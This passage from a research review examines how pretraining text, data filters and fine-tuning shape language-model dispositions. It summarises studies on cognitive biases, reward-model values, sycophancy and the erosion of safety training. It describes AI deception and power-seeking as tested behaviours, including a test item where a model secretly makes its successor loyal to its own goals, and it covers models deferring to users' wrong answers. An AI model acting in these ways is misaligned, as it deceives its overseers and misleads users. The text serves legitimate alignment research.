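This implies that, in language models, mutual adjustment between training stages can hide large opposed contributions behind moderate behaviour. A single pass through the stages need not do so, but it can. If the pretraining text happened to produce $g = -0.8$ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning, the later stage would again arrive at $c = 1.2$, and the finished model would be the same. Finding opposed contributions in a model would therefore not prove that its training stages had responded to each other.

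### Opposed genes in one embryo

Body size in mice is a real example of a moderate trait that depends on opposed contributions. In mammals, a few genes are active only in the copy inherited from one parent. According to the kinship theory, this results from a conflict over the mother's resources. If females mate with several males, a mother's other young may have different fathers, so an embryo's genes from its father gain more than those from its mother when it takes extra resources.

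In mouse embryos, the father's copy of *Igf2* promotes growth and the mother's copy of *Igf2r* limits it. According to *Cellular Functions of Genetically Imprinted Genes in Human and Mouse*, deleting *Igf2* restricts growth in the womb, and deleting *Igf2r* causes overgrowth. The deletions alone don't prove a conflict, since a body might use opposed signals just to control its size. The kinship theory gives a reason to expect conflict, because it predicts which parent's copy should promote growth and which should limit it.

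When only one gene is involved, the models predict a different outcome. *Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* describes models in which the total amount of a gene's product is

$$X = x_m + x_p$$

with one part from the mother's copy and one from the father's. The two copies favour different totals, but neither can produce less than nothing. The copy that favours a lower total therefore falls silent, and the other produces the amount that suits it. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* calls this the "loudest voice prevails" principle.

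The same limit would remove the hidden opposition from the invented example. If $g$ could not fall below zero, mutual adjustment would end at $g = 0$ and $c = 2/3$, as a single pass does. The earlier stage needs a way to push in the opposite direction, which *Igf2r* provides in the mouse. In training, documents that teach the opposite behaviour could provide it. A filter that only deletes examples of a behaviour may not, because it has no further effect once they are gone.

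Mutual adjustment doesn't always settle down, either. Scott and Queller (2019), in *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model*, modelled traits that two parties control jointly, such as the chance that a pathogen infects its host. Each party keeps evolving to move the trait towards its own optimum while its opponent evolves to move it back. Each therefore undergoes far more adaptive change than it would alone, with no lasting gain in fitness. One training run can't produce such an arms race because pretraining happens only once, although developers can pretrain again on revised data for their next model.

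### Developers who plan ahead

People who choose pretraining data usually know that fine-tuning will follow. In the example, a curator who still favours $z = 0$ can work out that the later stage will respond with $c = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-g)$. The final behaviour will then be

$$z = g + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-g) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}g$$

so lowering $g$ by 1 lowers the behaviour by only a third, because the later stage makes up the rest. The curator's best choice is $g = -4/11$, or about −0.36. The later stage answers with 0.91, and the behaviour ends at 0.55. Anticipation has brought back opposed contributions within a single run, though smaller ones than mutual adjustment produces. The earlier stage's score improves from −0.44 to −0.36, while the later stage's falls from −0.33 to −0.62.

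An obvious objection is that one company usually chooses every objective, so it has no reason to work against itself. If a developer wanted $z = 1$ and counted both costs, it would set both contributions to 0.4 and get a behaviour of 0.8. The Olmo team planned cooperatively in this way when it used sample instructions in midtraining.

But a single developer's training stages can still have conflicting objectives. One team chose all of Olmo 3's stages, and the stages still moved its chat scores in opposite directions. Developers can't score exactly what they want, so they use a different substitute at each stage, and these substitutes can conflict. Selective breeding may be a closer comparison than natural selection. A breeder chooses which traits to select for and the animals' living conditions, but can still get other traits that nobody chose.

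The shared weights are a more serious difficulty. Learning doesn't rewrite a person's DNA, but fine-tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, so we shouldn't expect to find $g$ and $c$ in separate parts of a network. They can still describe behaviour if, in any context, $g$ is what the base model would do and $c$ is the change that fine-tuning makes. The single-pass calculation works with this definition because it only requires that the later stage starts from the base model and is penalised for moving away from it.

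The mutual adjustment between genes and culture is harder to carry over to training. If developers train on both objectives at once, for example by mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning, each gradient step follows the combined slope, and both objectives act on every weight. Maximising $S_1 + S_2$ in the example gives $g = c = 2/9$.

| Arrangement | $g$ | $c$ | Behaviour | Behaviour without $c$ |
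|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Single pass, later stage anticipated | −0.36 | 0.91 | 0.55 | −0.36 |
| Mutual adjustment | −0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Both objectives trained together | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| One developer who favours $z = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Joint training and mutual adjustment produce nearly the same behaviour, 0.44 and 0.40, from very different contributions. The contributions oppose each other when each objective controls its own and ignores the other's loss. Genes and culture meet this condition because they are separate systems of inheritance. In AI development, teams that work on different stages and each revise their own after seeing the finished model are more likely to meet it than two losses in the same training step.

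## What pretraining, data curation and fine-tuning each contribute

To find out what one training stage contributes to a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that stage while holding the others fixed. Pretraining is so expensive that few have done this from the start of a model's training. The existing experiments vary different stages and measure different dispositions, and their results at first seem to conflict about where dispositions come from.

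### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. An example is anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number. To score a model for anchoring, they asked it what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74 percent. They scaled the difference between the answers to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model has the usual human bias, and a score near 0 means no systematic effect.

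Itzhak and colleagues call their method cross-tuning. It starts from two base models and the datasets that developers had used for supervised fine-tuning of each. OLMo-7B had been fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5-11B on Flan, which collects more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers fine-tuned both models on both datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in the resulting twelve models.

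The biases varied more with the base model than with the fine-tuning data. With each model's 32 scores treated as coordinates, models with different bases were on average 12 percent farther apart than models with the same base. Models with different fine-tuning data were only 4 percent farther apart than models with the same data. An algorithm sorted the models into two groups by their answers to individual scenarios, without any information about their training, and the groups matched the two bases with only two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on a different set of conversations.

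Cross-tuning resembles an adoption study, in which researchers compare adopted children with their biological parents, who gave them genes, and their adoptive parents, who raised them. The base model corresponds to the biological parents and the fine-tuning data to the adoptive home. This comparison is an inference. Adoption agencies may place children with families like their own, which makes inherited and learned resemblance hard to separate. Cross-tuning avoids this problem because researchers fine-tune every base model on every dataset.

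However, cross-tuning can't separate the effects of a base model's different features, just as an adoption study can't separate the effect of a mother's genes from that of her pregnancy. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture, pretraining text and how that text was filtered, and any of these could explain the difference in biases.

The result also depends on which alternatives the researchers compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the choice of base model raises or lowers a score by 0.2 and the choice of dataset raises or lowers it by 0.1. The base model then explains 80 percent of the variance. If the datasets differed more, so that the choice between them raised or lowered the score by 0.4, the base model would explain only 20 percent, even though its effect was the same. A two-by-two design therefore can't show that pretraining matters more in general. This experiment also doesn't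 test preference fine-tuning, because both datasets contain examples to imitate.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by prior knowledge instead of logic. Neither score showed a clear bias. After their developers' fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones, so fine-tuning on the same data usually moved the two models in opposite directions.

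The sum of log-odds in the earlier example can't produce this result, because there fine-tuning adds the same amount whatever the base model. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Individual scores are weak evidence for this because they varied between seeds. Even averages over three seeds correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

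### What reward models inherit

Pretraining can also affect preference fine-tuning through the reward model, because developers usually build reward models from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

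Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma did. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying models gave these words, even before any fine-tuning.

They then trained their own reward models from one small Llama and one small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a larger dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after that much training. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's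 abilities.

So the score used in a later stage can depend on an earlier one. If the reward model and the model being trained share a base, the base's bias affects the result twice. Suppose the base makes "Freedom" twice as likely as "Love" and also leads the reward model to score "Freedom" 0.1 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds by $e$, from 2 to about 5.4, even if human raters have no preference between the two. Genes can have a similar double effect in people, by influencing both a trait and whom a person prefers to copy.

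### Adding and removing text about AI

Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI.

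One of the four models was pretrained on unfiltered web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to find documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds, roughly 9 percent of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other text. The remaining two were pretrained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by other language models, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving as their developers and users would want, which the researchers call aligned, while the other's showed AI systems misbehaving in such situations.

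The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles, and language models had written thousands of the synthetic documents for each. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends to new situations.

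All four models then went through the same supervised and preference fine-tuning, using the Olmo 3 recipe. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after this fine-tuning, without a system prompt (a standing instruction about how to behave).

| Text about AI | Article questions, base model | Article questions, fine-tuned | Textbook questions, base model | Textbook questions, fine-tuned |
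|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| Removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and most of that effect remained after fine-tuning. Telling the fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless further reduced misaligned choices on the article questions, to 34 percent for the unfiltered model and 9 percent for the model trained with good examples.

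Here too, fine-tuning changed the log-odds of a misaligned choice by different amounts in different models. On the article questions, the change was −0.41 for the unfiltered model, nearly 0 for the filtered one, −1.03 for the one with bad examples and +0.41 for the one with good examples. The questions were worded slightly differently before and after fine-tuning, which could explain some of the variation but is unlikely to explain why the changes went in opposite directions. Tice and colleagues think the model with good examples got worse because the fine-tuning data dealt with dangerous requests from users, while their documents dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI.

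Surprisingly, the model with bad examples did better after fine-tuning than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained a series of models with about a billion parameters on clean web text and varying amounts of text from the abusive forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the data. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more abusive its writing was, but the better it recognised abuse.

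Li and colleagues then reduced the abuse by altering the models' internal activity during text generation. Up to a point, this worked better on models trained on more 4chan text. They think a model trained on little abusive text represents abuse in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it does more damage to those ideas. The experiment supports Tice and colleagues' suggestion only indirectly, because altering internal activity is not fine-tuning. Bad examples also had no such benefit when Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of base-model training, and about 45 percent of choices were misaligned after fine-tuning.

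The unfiltered model's baseline score of 45 percent may reflect confusion as much as a disposition to misbehave. Random guessing between two options gives 50 percent, and so does always choosing the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to prefer one position. The fall to 9 percent is much harder to explain by confusion.

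How well the good examples worked may also depend on how closely they resembled the test. Stories about kind and reliable AI companions, such as a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, improved answers to the same questions far less. Documents can still teach some values better than direct instruction. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), training on documents produced a score of 77 percent for compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for question-and-answer pairs, although the lead vanished after 5,000 unrelated training examples.

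The model with good examples lost some ability, and its average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 percent. The largest losses were on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where its score fell from 85 to 74 percent, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where it fell from 66 to 55. The model with bad examples lost almost as much, with an average of 46 and a PIQA score of 54, so the moral content of the documents is probably not the cause. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much of the difference is chance.

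### What data filters favour

Tice and colleagues chose text for its effect on behaviour, but most filters aim at quality or safety and may change dispositions by accident. Many quality filters rely, like Olmo 3's, on a classifier trained on good documents and ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a document $x$ the score

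$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities measure how common such a document is in the good set and on the web. Suppose that recipes make up 10 percent of both, while proofs make up 1 percent of the good set and 0.1 percent of the web. A recipe scores 0.5 and a proof about 0.91. The filter strongly prefers proofs, although recipes are ten times as common in the set it is supposed to imitate.

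Nait Saada and colleagues, most of them at Apple, confirmed the effect by training small models on more and less strictly filtered text. Stricter filtering usually improved the models' answers to science questions. With some sets of good examples, however, it made the models worse at predicting those examples than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The filter was selecting text unlike the average web page, which only partly overlaps with text that resembles the good examples.

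A quality filter is also a poor substitute for a safety filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that most sentences flagged by harm detectors remain in the data after quality filtering.

Safety filters also have side effects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters that developers use on pretraining text. One removes any sentence containing a word from a list of sexual terms, regardless of context. It flagged 77 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. It also flagged 99 percent of sentences about Central Americans, while a classifier trained to detect abuse flagged less than 1 percent of those sentences.

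These percentages look worse than they are, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which groups each filter affects most, but not what share of all text about a group the filters remove. The two students who judged a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. This figure may also be too high for web text in general, because the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed.

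Filtering with word lists can affect which dialects a dataset covers, as well as which subjects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open pretraining datasets, and notes that the word list used to filter the widely used C4 dataset removes a disproportionate amount of it. A model trained on the filtered text might treat speakers of the dialect differently, but these audits measured the text and not how models behave.

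### How approval can reward agreement

Raters can make a model more agreeable even if everyone who knows the facts prefers to see mistakes corrected. Suppose 40 percent of raters recognise a user's mistake and always choose the answer that corrects it. The other 60 percent don't recognise it, and 90 percent of the time they choose the answer that agrees with the user, because it seems friendlier. The agreeable answer then wins 54 percent of comparisons.

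In the usual method, a reward model learns to make the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds that one beats the other, which here is

$$\log\frac{0.54}{0.46} \approx 0.16$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. A model that agreed with a quarter of such mistakes before fine-tuning would agree with more than 60 percent of them afterwards.

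Raters may also favour a pleasing manner when accuracy doesn't distinguish the answers. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, observes that if both answers to a mathematics question are correct, choosing between them can't reinforce correctness, only something else, such as brevity or an authoritative voice.

In the test described earlier, Shapira and colleagues found such a reward for agreement on a sizeable minority of questions. But they tested reward models rather than people, and a reward model's preferences can come partly from the base model it was trained from.

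### Sycophancy before and after fine-tuning

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base models from five families with their fine-tuned versions. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that a wrong answer was right, irrelevant facts, or worked examples with wrong answers. They counted a flip whenever a model answered the plain question correctly but switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

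| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, fine-tuned model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

Four of the base models hardly ever followed the cues. The counts may exaggerate the difference, because a model that can answer fewer questions has fewer chances to flip, but the difference is still large among the questions the model could answer.

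Qwen is a clear exception, since its base model flipped more often than its fine-tuned one. Its developers had used earlier fine-tuned models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, but their comparison can't test it. If it is the cause, data curation gave this base model a disposition that usually appears during fine-tuning.

The researchers also looked for the tendency inside the models. Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. For each cue, the researchers averaged these numbers over the prompts where the model flipped and over those where it didn't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then measured how often a randomly chosen prompt that caused a flip lay further along this direction than one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and the fine-tuned models averaged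 between 0.69 and 0.82.

Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so Gupta and colleagues grouped the prompts by how the fine-tuned version had responded and looked for a difference between the groups in the base model. Because some questions are harder than others, they subtracted the score for the same questions without the cue. The remaining score was between 0.01 and 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen, compared with 0.20 to 0.31 above chance in the fine-tuned models. They conclude that alignment tuning, their term for all fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, amplifies the direction three- to fivefold.

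This conclusion overstates the case for sycophancy. The two sets of figures have different baselines, and they average over several cues, most of which have nothing to do with a user's opinion. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the fine-tuned models scored 0.83 and the base models scored 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the base models without the cue. The fine-tuned score is 0.33 above chance. The base score is 0.20 above chance, or 0.17 above the score without the cue. The fine-tuned margin is less than twice the base margin on either measure. Base models therefore seem to represent the user's opinion already, though it seldom affects their output, and fine-tuning seems mainly to change their behaviour.

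The direction also accounts for only part of the behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activity, the models recovered the correct answer in 7 to 20 percent of the cases where they had flipped.

OLMo 2 could be tested after each stage of fine-tuning. Among questions it could answer, the share of flips rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. By then the direction was about as clear as in the finished model. So approval can't be the main source of this model's susceptibility. Learning to imitate an assistant may be enough, perhaps because most of the training examples reward taking the user's words seriously. But this is one model answering with a single letter, and preferences may matter more in longer conversations about a user's opinions or work.

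### Mattsson's replicator model

Mattsson uses the replicator equation to work out when human feedback produces good behaviour. In the model, a judge compares answers from two language models, each of which is either aligned or misaligned. The payoffs are the chances of winning:

| Answers | First model's payoff | Second model's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both aligned | $a$ | $b$ |
| Only the first aligned | $1-\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
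| Only the second aligned | $\varepsilon$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |
| Both misaligned | $c$ | $d$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the judge mistakenly prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one, and $a+b = c+d = 1$. If $p$ is the share of the first model's answers that are aligned, and $q$ is the same share for the second, the replicator equation gives

$$\dot p = p(1-p)\,\big[\,q(a-\varepsilon) + (1-q)(1-\varepsilon-c)\,\big]$$

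The equation for $q$ has the same form. Suppose the judge makes mistakes 10 percent of the time and otherwise has no preference, so $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are all 0.5. The bracket is then 0.4 whatever the second model does, and aligned answers take over in both models.

Suppose the judge strongly favours the second model whenever the two behave alike, so that $a$ and $c$ are 0.05. If the second model is always aligned, the first wins 5 percent of the time if it is also aligned and 10 percent if it is misaligned, because it then benefits from the judge's mistakes. Mattsson concludes that training settles with the first model misaligned and the second aligned.

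The payoffs don't quite support this. Once the first model is misaligned, the second wins 90 percent of the time by staying aligned but 95 percent by becoming misaligned too. The two shares cycle instead of settling, with an average of about 6 percent of the first model's answers aligned and 94 percent of the second's. Mattsson's outcome is roughly right as an average, and exactly right if the judge favours one model only when both answers are aligned, with $a$ at 0.05 and $c$ at 0.5.

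A more serious weakness is the assumption that the judge's favouritism disappears when only one answer is aligned. A judge who still favoured the second model in that case would give the first no incentive to misbehave. The result that a biased judge can reward misalignment therefore holds only for a rather unusual kind of bias.

Sycophancy can be modelled with a simpler change. In the earlier example, raters preferred the agreeable answer 54 percent of the time, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.54. If the judge has no favourite model, the bracket is −0.04 whatever the other model does, and agreement eventually takes over completely. Mattsson's analysis doesn't cover this case because it assumes the judge usually recognises the better answer. It also has no KL penalty, so the base model affects how long the takeover takes but not the outcome. With the penalty, training on the same raters' preferences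 would multiply the odds of agreement by 5, and a model that rarely agreed with mistakes before fine-tuning would still agree with fewer of them afterwards than one that often did.

### Two senses of where a disposition starts

Itzhak and colleagues trace cognitive biases to pretraining, while Gupta and colleagues trace a similar susceptibility to fine-tuning. These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compare models before and after fine-tuning, which shows how much fine-tuning changes their behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with one another, which shows what explains their differences. Similarly, better food can make a generation taller than its parents, even though the tallest children still tend to have the tallest parents.

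In most of the model families tested, the tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion first appears during fine-tuning, and some cognitive biases also first appear then. However, differences in cognitive biases between finished models depend more on the base model than on fine-tuning. The base model also influences which values a reward model prefers. A model's expectations of how an AI behaves can originate in a small share of the pretraining text. The effect of good examples in that text was visible before fine-tuning and still distinguished the models afterwards.

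The studies disagree about whether curators should remove bad examples. Removing text about AI made the base model choose better, but most of that advantage disappeared in fine-tuning, after which the model trained on extra bad examples performed better. Li and colleagues' results also count against removal, but bad examples added late in training did harm, which supports removing them. The kind of example and when it is added evidently both matter, but no experiment has varied them separately.

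None of these experiments varies pretraining text, curation and preference fine-tuning together, so they can't show how much each stage's effect depends on the others. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000. An experiment using two bodies of pretraining text, each with and without a filter, would need four such models, or about $140,000. Fine-tuning each model on two sets of preferences would add comparatively little.

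## Which earlier dispositions survive later training

The good examples that Tice and colleagues added to their pretraining text still improved their models' choices after fine-tuning. A disposition may last because later training does nothing to change it. Or a model may tend to return to what it learned first, which would make fine-tuning fragile even if nobody tried to undo it.

### The elasticity hypothesis

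In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a spring and called it elasticity. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program can store text compactly by giving shorter codes to more probable tokens. A token with predicted probability $p$ needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is its contribution to the pretraining loss in different units. Training that lowers the loss therefore also shortens the code for the training text.

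Ji and colleagues treat a model trained in several stages as a compressor with limited capacity that must store all the stages' datasets together. The probabilities it learns are then an average over the datasets, weighted by size, so pretraining text has the most influence. They prove that adding a small third dataset worsens the compression of both earlier ones, and that the effect on the smaller one is about $k$ times as large, where $k$ is the ratio of the larger one's size to the smaller one's. The proof assumes a particular distribution for how often different texts occur, and they name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

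A simpler argument gives the same ratio. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the sizes of the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ the model's average losses on them. A model that compresses both together as well as possible minimises $N_1L_1 + N_2L_2$. At the minimum, a small change in the weights leaves this total unchanged, so

$$N_1\,\Delta L_1 + N_2\,\Delta L_2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta L_2 = -\frac{N_1}{N_2}\,\Delta L_1$$

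A change that slightly lowers the loss on pretraining text therefore raises the loss on fine-tuning text $N_1/N_2$ times as much, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Tice and colleagues' models were trained on about 550 billion tokens before fine-tuning and about 4 billion during supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of nearly 140. Ji and colleagues compare the relation to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

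But this argument holds only at the joint minimum, and training in stages doesn't optimise for it. After pretraining, fine-tuning follows the slope of $L_2$ alone. If it ran until $L_2$ stopped falling, small changes to the model would barely affect $L_2$, and the ratio would disappear. Real fine-tuning usually stops earlier, so elasticity remains possible, but the theory describes a model trained on everything at once. Experiments have to show whether it also holds for a single pass through the stages.

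### Evidence for and against a pull

Ji and colleagues predict resistance, meaning that a model is harder to train away from its pretrained behaviour than back towards it. They also predict rebound, meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster when training reverses direction.

One experiment tested for resistance by saving three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then training earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones and the reverse. Across three models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots, training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later snapshot was trained on the earlier one's answers, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. However, loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If the earlier snapshots wrote more repetitive answers, a model would reach a lower loss on them even if it had no tendency to return to its earlier behaviour.

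To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first stage started the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. A fast drop alone is weak evidence of rebound, because a higher score has further to fall and the second dataset was pushing scores down. It is harder to explain in this way why the models with more first-stage training ended up below the others.

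Later training unrelated to safety is a cleaner test of whether earlier dispositions survive. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each produced. Before this training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 2.1 percent of the time with Qwen 2.5 and 3.2 percent with Llama 3.1. Training on examples with the largest gradients raised these rates to 18.4 and 15.1 percent, while training on examples with moderate gradients raised them only to 5.8 and 4.9 percent.

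The models trained on large-gradient examples also ended up closer to their base models, with a KL divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.18 for Qwen and 0.51 instead of 0.68 for Llama. Bach and colleagues see this as partial support for elasticity. But the large-gradient examples were mostly questions with very short answers, whereas aligned models tend to write at length. Learning to answer briefly may have undone part of the assistant's style and, with it, some of its caution. The comparison is also only between fine-tuned models, so it doesn't establish that any of them moved closer to the base model than the aligned model had been.

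Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity, a pull back towards pretrained behaviour, and didn't find it. They trained their four fine-tuned models further on about 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, and the models generally kept the rates of misaligned choices they had after fine-tuning. Elasticity should have moved each model back towards its base model's rate. For the model with bad examples, that would have meant a rise from 27 percent towards 51 percent.

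This is fairly good evidence against a strong pull, but some of the extra training may have helped keep the answers steady. That part reused multiple-choice questions from midtraining, which supervised fine-tuning had already repeated, and the test of misalignment was also multiple choice.

Another result from Tice and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a pull that grows with the amount of data. They gave one model good examples only at the very end of base-model training, where the examples made up half of an extra billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had seen eleven times as many tokens of good examples, spread throughout its training.

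### What a reversal leaves behind

A model that goes back to its old behaviour can still differ from the original model. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models in three stages. In one experiment, they used safe answers to harmful requests, then unsafe answers, then safe answers again. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews, and with harmful and sound advice. Each stage used 8,192 examples.

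The second stage of training quickly reversed the effects of the first, however long the first had lasted. This happened whether the harmful advice or the sound advice came first. A model trained on harmful advice lost most of its bad behaviour after only a few training steps on sound advice.

Huang and colleagues explain the reversals with an equation for the probability $S$ of an aligned answer. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one answer doesn't spill over to others. A training step then changes $S$ in proportion to

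$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i a_i p_i - \sum_j b_j p_j}_{\text{driving force}} \;\underbrace{-\,S\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of the model's aligned answers that take form $i$, $b_j$ is the same for its other answers, and $p$ is how often each answer appears in the training text. The sums of squares measure how concentrated each group of answers is in a few forms. For example, $\sum a_i^2$ is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often. If aligned answers make up 90 percent of the total and the other answers are spread evenly over ten forms, the rebound force is −0.89 with a single refusal and −0.08 with ten.

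This equation doesn't include the pretraining data, because the rebound force depends only on the model's current output. The rebound force also doesn't move the model by itself, because the driving force exactly cancels it when the training text matches that output.

Huang and colleagues tested the role of narrowness by teaching models to refuse with one fixed sentence, with ten sentences, with ordinary varied answers, or with answers rewritten in ten styles. The models started out equally safe, but those with narrower training lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used general instruction data unrelated to safety. This might help explain why Tice and colleagues, who had fine-tuned on more than two million varied conversations, saw no reversion, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

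The researchers then tested whether any effects of the first stage remained after the reversal. They stopped the second stage when a model's behaviour score returned to its level from before the first stage, and measured the probability the model gave to the first-stage text. The table shows the increase in average probability per token over the base model, from one run of Gemma 2 2B.

| First-stage steps | Safe answers | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Harmful advice |
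|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25% | 11% | 12% | 27% |
| 256 | 31% | 12% | 13% | 23% |
| 512 | 37% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| 1,024 | 40% | 13% | 14% | 21% |

Some of the increase may come from the second stage, which also taught the models to answer such requests or write film reviews, while the base model had learned neither. The figures also rose with the length of the first stage, from 25 to 40 percent for safe answers, which is better evidence that the first stage had a lasting effect. This rise was small for film reviews and irregular for harmful advice, but two more runs gave broadly similar results.

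The trace also affected later learning. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster in the third, although all began that stage with about the same score. A pull towards pretraining could return a model to its old behaviour, but it would not explain why relearning speed depends on the length of the first stage. Selection models that track only a variant's frequency can't explain this either. In the recursion for learning from teachers, a trait found in 10 percent of people has the same future whether it was once rare or universal.

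### The order of the pretraining data

Fine-tuning can also hide differences that began in pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language of short personal profiles. The language had rules, such as that anyone called Bob is a builder. For one group of 20 models, 40 percent of the sentences broke a rule throughout pretraining. For another 20, the share rose steadily from 5 to 80 percent, so both groups saw about the same total number of violations. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on sentences that followed the rules.

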